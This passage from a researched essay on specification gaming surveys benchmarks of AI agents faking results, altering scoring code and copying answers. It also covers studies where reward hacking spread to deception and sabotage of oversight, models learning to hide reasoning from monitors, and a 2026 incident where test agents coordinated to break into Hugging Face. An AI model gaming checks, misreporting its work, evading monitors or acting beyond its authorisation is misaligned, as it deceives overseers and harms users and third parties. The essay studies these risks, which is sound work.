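Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat every possible behaviour as a point inside a many-sided solid, with one arrow pointing toward higher proxy reward and another toward higher true reward. If the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy arrow also raises true reward. But the path eventually reaches a wall of the solid and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower true reward. If the designer knows that the arrows are at most 30 degrees apart, a path that has turned less than 60 degrees from the proxy arrow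 is still within 90 degrees of the true one. They prove that stopping at that limit prevents any fall in true reward.

The rule is cautious and can give up reward that further training would have gained. It also requires the designer to know how wrong the proxy might be, and it is hard to see how a designer could estimate that for a language model.

### How often finished models game their tasks

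People outside a developer can rarely run experiments like these on commercial models, because they would need to control the training. They can give a finished model tasks that have a shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. This measures how frequent specification gaming is, but not whether the model has been optimised past the point where its performance on the intended objective starts to fall.

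*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model worked as an agent that could run code and edit files, on tasks such as processing data or tracing a fault through server logs. Every task could be solved honestly, but common weaknesses in how such tests are set up also allowed shortcuts. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. In one run, an agent told to train a machine-learning model invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file instead of the model.

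Thaman used a set of fixed rules to search the logs for six kinds of exploit, including copying leaked answers, altering the scoring code and faking intermediate results. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

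The samples are small, with ten instances in each of four task families, so the zeros are compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent. Each model has about 60 scored steps per family (ten instances of six steps), so one exploit should give a rate of 1.7 percent, yet some models have family rates of 0.4 percent. Averaging may explain this, but only the large differences seem reliable.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games. They gave the model access to a mock file system and hid the shortcuts there, such as the solution to a puzzle or the instructions given to an opponent. A program recorded whether the model used them. Twelve models each played every game in five runs of three rounds. The average rate of use across four kinds of shortcut ranged from 8.5 percent of runs for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

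Rates varied widely by model and by kind of shortcut. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs but looked up the hidden solution in only 10 percent. GPT-5.4 mini exploited bugs in the game's code in 40 percent of runs but never used the other three kinds of shortcut. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Some of the behaviour may also be less like cheating than the label suggests, since a model might open a file simply because nobody has told it not to. When the researchers explicitly forbade hacking in a separate test of five models, rates fell for all of them, though not to zero.

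*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used real software instead of games. Gui chose 20 difficult problems that people had already solved in three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). He gave each of nine models three attempts in a sealed environment. He had removed every trace of the published solutions from it, so the models could look for them but not find them. Eight of the models were recent ones from Chinese developers, and the ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a baseline.

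Gui reports which kinds of attempt he saw for each model and problem, but doesn't give rates or rank the models. Nearly every model tried to find the existing solution on at least some problems, usually after legitimate work had stalled. Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria for such an attempt on only one problem, which concerned a fault in a build system, and Gui thinks inspecting installed packages was a reasonable way to work on it. Some other entries may also reflect legitimate work, because programmers have good reasons to look through installed libraries. He believes models learned to search for existing solutions in training environments that leaked answers, but the study didn't test this because it examined only finished models.

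The widest range comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tasks 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

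Gray Swan's own announcement differs slightly, giving a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the best group and listing the OpenAI model as GPT-6 Astra. It does not explain how the scenarios work. If each of the 25 scenarios were attempted once, a single failure would give a rate of 4 percent, so the 0.8 percent rate presumably averages repeated attempts at the same scenarios. Such an average is weak evidence of how the model would do on 25 different scenarios. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, though it says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the findings.

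Specification gaming rates from different tests are not directly comparable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the rate depends on the tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected gaming by OpenAI's o3 in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on another collection, which included a task that o3 eventually gamed in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have made the shortcut easier to find and given the model the idea of using it.

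### Whether reinforcement learning increases gaming

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning comes closer to varying optimisation strength. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mainly on problems with checkable answers.

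The experiments used eight settings, most of them outside programming. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, a customer service assistant can raise its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. Gaming increased in every pair after the training, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. An increase of 170 percent would raise a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The average relative increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which is consistent with the training's focus on mathematics and code.

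Greater competence may explain part of the rise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to have any chance of gaming them. Training that made a model better at everything would then raise its rate of gaming without changing its inclination to cheat.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial training. V3, which then learned mainly from example answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent. R1-Zero, which went straight from the initial training to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent, about 23 times as high. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, another model in the same family, and found a rate only 56 percent higher for R1 on their own tasks. Both comparisons found a higher rate than V3's, but the size of the difference depends on the tasks and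 on the rest of the training. Thaman acknowledges that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their training after the initial stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Gaming can also be hard to produce on purpose. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt using about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Models from the Qwen family learned to game very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. After training on examples of gaming, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour to new problems much more readily than Qwen models did. Whether a model learns to exploit a flawed reward therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the model was like beforehand.

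More search at the time of use has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let six models reason at greater length before acting, and all six gamed more with high effort than with low, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. The two Claude models they tested gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

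### Difficulty and capability

Models gamed harder tasks more in all three studies that examined difficulty. Thaman made his tasks harder with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution grew from 12 actions to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Roth and colleagues found the same in most of their games when they made them harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in a word puzzle. In Gui's study, more models tended to try to game the harder problems, and none tried on two of the easier ones.

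Thaman's explanation is that a model takes a shortcut when the shortcut is simpler than the honest route. When he chained steps together, the shortcut rate also depended on length. It was low for one or two steps and jumped at the fifth, the first step whose result the model could not check itself.

The table gives Thaman's figures for nine of his models, in order of how often they completed the standard tasks.

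| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

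Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 complete almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions o3 took shortcuts in more than 11 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 took none. The three models that completed fewer than 80 percent of tasks all have exploit rates below 1 percent, while the rates of the ten that completed more range from 0 to 13.9 percent. One plausible explanation is that a model needs a certain competence to find shortcuts, and beyond that point its training determines whether it takes them.

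Completion rates are a flawed measure of capability because a copied answer can count as correct. NIST, the US standards institute, says evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes in their own tasks for similar reasons. On GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software run faster, o3 fell from second place to sixth when the adjustment described in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* excluded gamed solutions.

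Roth and colleagues avoid the problem by recording how often a model wins without taking a shortcut. Across their twelve models, the correlation between this win rate and the rate of gaming is only about 0.3. It falls to about 0.1 without Gemma 4 31B, which won least often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won nearly the same share of their honest games (58 and 57 percent), but their rates of gaming were 9.5 and 25.9 percent.

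The differences between developers are more consistent across tests. An xAI model gamed the most in both the Nishimura-Gasparian and Roth studies and did badly in Gray Swan's. Claude models had the lowest or close to the lowest rates in every test that included them, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Thaman's. OpenAI's position seems to have improved, since o3 had the second-highest rate in Thaman's test and the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest in Gray Swan's. The tests differ too much to establish a precise trend, but a developer can evidently make a stronger model that games less often than other developers' models on the same tasks.

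The older experiments are good evidence for step 2, which says that stronger optimisation *can* widen the gap between proxy and intention. Gao and colleagues saw the gap widen as they optimised, and Pan and colleagues saw true reward fall as agents improved. The current tests undermine the bolder claim that every more capable generation games its objectives more often. Greater capability and more training on a flawed reward both count as optimisation strength, but they may have different effects. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks tends to increase gaming when other things are roughly equal, but developers train their models differently, and those differences can outweigh the effect.

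Low rates of specification gaming on a fixed test may understate how often stronger models do it in use. A task that was hard for last year's model is easier for this year's, so the new model has less need of a shortcut. If people then give it harder work, its rate in use could stay the same or go up. To tell whether a model has become less prone to gaming or the test has just become easier for it, an evaluator would have to make the tasks harder as models improve.

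The test environment also has a large effect on gaming. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and completion rates barely changed. The models were the same, so most of the gaming in his test depended on weaknesses that an evaluator could remove. He expects such fixes to help less as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

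### Severity and detection

A rate of gaming counts every exploit equally, whether the model reads an opponent's instructions in a word game or disables a safety check. A model that gamed 60 percent of trivial tasks might do less damage than one that gamed 1 percent of important ones. Gui is unusual in grading attempts by severity, but he grades them by how far the model strayed from where a programmer would normally look, not by how much harm would follow, and no harm could follow in a sealed environment.

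Frequent minor gaming may nevertheless make serious gaming more likely. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on tasks where gaming did only minor harm. Successful gaming on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may partly have learned the format. The researchers also deliberately trained the models on examples of gaming, which a developer would try to avoid.

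Every rate also depends on what the test can detect. Roth and colleagues can be certain whether a model used a shortcut they planted, but their program doesn't look for any others. Thaman's rules cover six known categories, and he describes his rates as lower bounds. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching gaming in programming tasks. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Unclear cases are harder to judge, and they probably matter more as models improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways. If so, a falling rate alone can't show whether a model games less or is harder to catch.

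Reading a model's written reasoning helps to detect exploits but is not enough. In Thaman's test, the models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit justification for 72 percent of their exploits, often describing them as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that relied on such statements would have missed the other 28 percent. Outsiders often see less of the reasoning, because the developers of most of the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied release only a summary of it or none at all.

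Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model say that it might be under evaluation, but a model could have suspected this without saying so. Recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked out that it was probably in a benchmark and used that as a clue to where the answer might be. A few days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

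## Whether specification gaming leads to serious harm

Step 3 of the argument is that the gap between a proxy and what people intended can cause serious harm. The boat in the lagoon harmed nobody, and most of the shortcuts testers have recorded since then did little more than waste a run. Many accounts of how serious harm might happen involve a capable system that pursues only its proxy and will sacrifice anything else for it, but it isn't obvious that training produces such systems.

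### Reward and goals

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks specification gaming generally does not lead to serious harm. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. The robot was not working out how to get the button pressed, so the presses do not strengthen that kind of reasoning. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize the button. It may have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

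Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward. He accepts that such systems are possible and expects many trained agents to care about reward a little, but he does not expect reward to be their main motive.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object in the room, training cannot favour seeking reward over seeking red things. Training was ambiguous in the same way for the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level.

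Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually score higher by choosing actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour pursuing reward. That advantage disappears only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. He also thought evolution was a weak analogy, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that brings reward.

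Christiano's reply is most persuasive when the reward is misspecified, because seeking reward and doing the task then lead to different actions. The robot example may also fit language models poorly. The robot starts with no information about buttons, but a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already produce some reasoning about scores, which reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

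Some evidence supports Christiano. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This is not quite Turner's test, because a model can follow a grader's preferences while still trying to complete the task.

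This dispute has limited bearing on step 3, because a flawed reward strengthens whatever behaviour earns it, whether or not the model has any aim that involves reward. A coding model that gets a high reward for writing the expected test results into its program will do this more often, and its users will get broken software whatever its motive. The motive matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A model with bad habits will mostly repeat them in situations that resemble its training, while a model that works out what will score well could find new ways to cheat in unfamiliar situations and would have a reason to interfere with the scoring itself.

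Maier and colleagues have a more general reason to doubt that a trained model does what its objective specifies. They break down the shortfall between the trained model and the best possible one:

Shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

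The theorems about complete optimisation assume a system that fully maximises its objective, so they apply less well to models that fall short. But this shortfall is not very reassuring, because a model that fails to maximise a bad proxy does not necessarily do what people want.

### Knowing what people want

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was meant to finish one. A modern language model asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list can explain why turning patients away would be the wrong way to do it. This suggests that misspecification should become less of a problem as models improve, because they can infer what people mean even when the instructions or the reward leave it out.

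For a 2025 report, METR tested whether o3 games tasks because it misunderstands what users want. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and METR would compare the program's output with a known correct answer. The program o3 wrote disabled a step needed to measure its running time and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may still explain some of the gaming.

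METR also tried adding instructions to a task about making a training script run faster. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to game the task. Rogero reproduces the rates, which correspond to these counts:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to game it (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
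| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The script will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With so few runs, a difference of two or three means little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the gaming. Similar instructions did reduce gaming in Roth and colleagues' text games.

METR acknowledges that the Alzheimer's scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 could probably tell, so o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. The ten "no" answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it considered the problem while planning. METR knew of only one instance of similar cheating among the people who did its tasks for comparison, although they earned more for higher scores. It notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

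The results suggest that a model can identify what people want without acting on it. METR's explanation is that its tasks look more like the training that teaches models to get high scores than the training that teaches them to follow instructions. If so, METR accepts that more instruction-following training, in more varied settings, might solve the problem.

Developers can also use one model's understanding of intentions to monitor another model's work for cheating. But METR warns against simply penalising the model being trained whenever the monitor catches it, since this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. Rogero notes that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning can learn to disguise that reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR suggests that developers instead fix the flaw in the scoring when a monitor finds an exploit.

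### From cheating to wider misconduct

If models only gamed their tasks, the direct harm would mostly be bad work that looks good. It would be more worrying if learning to cheat also made a model more likely to deceive people or resist their control.

Anthropic studied specification gaming in November 2025, using the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to make its products. According to Rogero, models that learned to game their tasks also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behavior in casual conversation but not in more complex tasks. Someone who tested such a model only by chatting with it would probably have thought the problem was solved.

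The more successful remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that gaming the task is acceptable. The model may still exploit the flaw, but doing so no longer defies its instructions, and the developer can still see where the reward is weak. The method's success suggests that the wider misconduct depends on more than the exploit itself, perhaps on whether the model learns to do things it has been told not to do. Rogero cautions that the reasons it works are poorly understood. Later work found gaps in the method, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other safeguards. Rogero calls the increase in misconduct drastic but does not give rates, and he writes for an institute that campaigns for strict limits on AI development.

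Other experiments trained models on examples of cheating. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a thousand examples of gaming on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poetry and simple functions, and trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and two Qwen models on them. The models then gamed new kinds of tasks. In some cases they also showed emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that arises from narrow training. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* had already found that gaming can carry over from one setting to another, sometimes when models were rewarded for high scores rather than trained on examples.

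Like the study of low-harm gaming described earlier, experiments that teach cheating by example may overstate the danger. The setup in Anthropic's study is closer to what a developer might do by accident.

OpenAI's results are less clear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to game its reward and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of gaming. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the paper's main measure. But in a separate test, the o3-mini version sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model that had not learned to game. In the GPT-4o version, a feature of internal activity that the researchers associate with a toxic persona was more active than in a comparison model.

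Whether researchers find that gaming spreads may therefore depend on how they measure it. The human-feedback result in Anthropic's study suggests that a test of conversational answers could miss misconduct that appears only when a model is doing a complicated task. The evidence shows that gaming can spread to wider misconduct, but these experiments don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training.

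### Harm from products in use

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, are the oldest large-scale systems whose misspecified objectives may have caused serious harm. They typically rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies, as a proxy for what users value.

There is better evidence that engagement is a flawed proxy for what users want than that optimising for it has damaged society. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant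 effect on political polarisation. However, three months may be too short to show an effect, and a feed could do harm in other ways.

The cause is clearer in the case of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update days after releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so approval was a poor proxy for good advice. OpenAI acknowledged that such a model could validate doubts, fuel anger or encourage impulsive actions. It is hard to say how much harm the update did in those few days.

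A badly wrong reward does not necessarily cause serious harm. One case from 2026 was almost entirely due to misspecification and did hardly any damage. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which developed the same habit.

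Cheating also occurs in ordinary programming work. Rogero describes an analysis of real coding-agent sessions by Transluce, a research organisation, which found high rates of agents misreporting their success and weakening monitoring and review. Transluce considered the behaviour flagrant or highly consequential in nearly 2 percent of the transcripts. These failures affect actual users, but the analysis did not examine how the agents were trained, so it is uncertain how much of the behaviour came from a flawed reward.

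### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

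METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI allowed outside researchers to carry out on its premises, traces the attack to how the agents expected their work to be scored. Many had impossible tasks because an unintended fault in the benchmark meant that nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But from reading the paper that described ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and reject any obtained in the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool this check, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked.

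As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags. Much of their effort, including the attack on another company, therefore went into defeating a check that did not exist.

METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The system found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' work for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and says the two motives are often hard to separate.

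The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering, and the agent that proposed it complied. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

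The July 2026 attack is stronger evidence than the o3 experiment against the idea that understanding people's intentions is enough. METR could not rule out that o3 would behave better if it believed the stakes were real. In the July attack, the target was a real company, and agents wrote about it as a real company while they continued the attack.

It is harder to say how far a misspecified objective was responsible. ExploitGym was meant to measure an agent's ability to exploit a particular flaw, and it used a passing score as a proxy. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so the benchmark was misspecified for those tasks. But the score was used for evaluation, not as a training reward, so the agents must have acquired their persistence in pursuing it before the test began. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

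Rogero offers a partial explanation, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. For more than two months, OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system during training, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Rogero concludes that the training had rewarded agents for working together to find exploits. This conclusion is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the later attack it explains.

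Score-seeking alone does not explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Several had already concluded that they could not pass, so they may have given up little by volunteering. But METR also found frequent reasoning about helping peers or the group, which no scorer measured, and misgeneralisation may explain this better than a flawed proxy does.

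The harm also required a security failure, because agents with the same objectives could not have attacked Hugging Face if OpenAI had kept them isolated as it intended. Misspecification probably contributed, but so did OpenAI's earlier training and the broken tasks.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations had been wrongly configured (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). An agent that attacks a real company because someone set up its test incorrectly may be following its instructions. That would be closer to an ordinary mistake than to specification gaming, and correcting the reward would not prevent it. Rogero nevertheless cites the Anthropic incidents among the evidence that models' exploits are becoming more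 elaborate. The two explanations are compatible if the faulty set-up gave the models the opportunity and their training influenced how they used it.

### Extrapolating to catastrophe

In 2025, METR described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)". The models gamed their tasks in obvious ways and often explained what they were doing, and their programs usually failed in ways that a user would soon notice. METR thought this behaviour would do substantial harm only in rather contrived scenarios. The goblins and the flattery fit METR's description fairly well, since people noticed both and OpenAI could trace each to a particular reward.

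METR was more concerned about indirect harm. Developers hope to use AI systems to automate AI safety research. Progress in making models more capable is easier to measure, for example by how fast a program runs, than progress in making them safer. Models that game whatever is measured might therefore speed up capabilities research while producing safety research that only looks convincing. Gaming also makes models harder to assess, so a developer or regulator could misjudge how dangerous a model is. According to Rogero, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR did not treat the results as a robust measure of its abilities.

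Later findings make the word "benign" harder to apply to newer models. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that these companies' own agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep operating by themselves and nobody knows about it, and that they might have a motive for doing so. This does not mean that METR had found one. After the Hugging Face attack, one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in their personal opinion, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

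The argument that these cases could lead to catastrophe usually depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire resources, avoid being switched off and resist correction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) raises the concern that more capable systems will exploit flawed proxies more effectively and may seek power in doing so. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) focuses on systems that can plan and that understand how power would help them. It argues that if such a system has the wrong objective, it may try to gain and keep power over people because power is useful for many other purposes.

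Maier and colleagues go further and argue that optimisation itself favours resistance to control, because a system that gets round its restrictions has more ways to reach a high score. They conclude that unlimited optimisation is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. This conclusion assumes instrumental convergence, and they acknowledge that some researchers dispute whether such convergence is inevitable. Turner's argument is one reason for doubt, because a model that has learned a collection of habits might never pursue any single goal so thoroughly.

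The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. This looks like a small instance of instrumental convergence, since those resources would be useful for many purposes. But the agents' behavior was far from that of a system that deliberately disempowers humanity. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. METR also found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and the agents' efforts to alter the records of their own actions seemed directed at the automated scorer.

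In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what it would take to test the extreme version of the claim, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". This is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The weak version of the hypothesis concerns only unlimited optimisation, so it could be true without implying that any real system will optimise to that extent.

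A representative argument that a powerful AI system would cause human extinction starts from the premise that any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect. A powerful system with an imperfect goal would have a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. People depend on that environment, so enough disruption would kill them. The final premise is that restrictions on the system will eventually fail, because it could act through people or other machines, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something that nobody foresaw. The July attack is some evidence for this last premise, since agents helped one another get past restrictions, but it is little evidence about whether a far more capable system would cause extinction.

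An experiment could not safely test the whole argument. Kovarik and colleagues point out that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. A mathematical model would be safer, but to be informative it must represent the features on which the argument depends:

- Human concerns cannot be basic ingredients of the model. An environment with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying which is which.
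- The system must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. CoastRunners lets the boat crash, but that is not enough.
- The system must have at least one realistic way round its restrictions, such as other agents who respond to what it does.

The earlier two-good example illustrating Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem fails the first of these conditions because it treats what people value as two basic quantities. It can show how an incomplete proxy might reduce human welfare without limit, but not whether an AI system in a world like ours would do so.

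A model that meets the conditions is more complex, and a rigorous argument also requires experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for a realistic simulation of the world. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the processes that would lead to extinction, whether or not the risk is real. If they are right, the lack of a convincing formal model is only weak evidence against the risk, but those who consider extinction the likely result also have no proof.

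## How the risk is turned into a case for outside oversight

The theorems and experiments behind steps 1 to 3 are about machines. To conclude who should oversee developers, advocates have to add premises about companies and regulators, and these premises differ. Arguments from the burden of proof and from the need to verify developers' claims support inspecting what developers build, while arguments that some systems cannot be tested, or that nobody can predict when optimisation will turn harmful, support restricting what developers may build.

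### The burden of proof

In July 2023 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee. His *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people build machines that achieve objectives and then supply the objectives. The most obvious way for this to fail is misspecification, which he calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. Russell adds that a more intelligent machine can prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve its objective.

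His early example is social media, where he claims that algorithms trained to maximise engagement learned to manipulate people and polarise societies. The experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram gives little support to the claim about polarisation.

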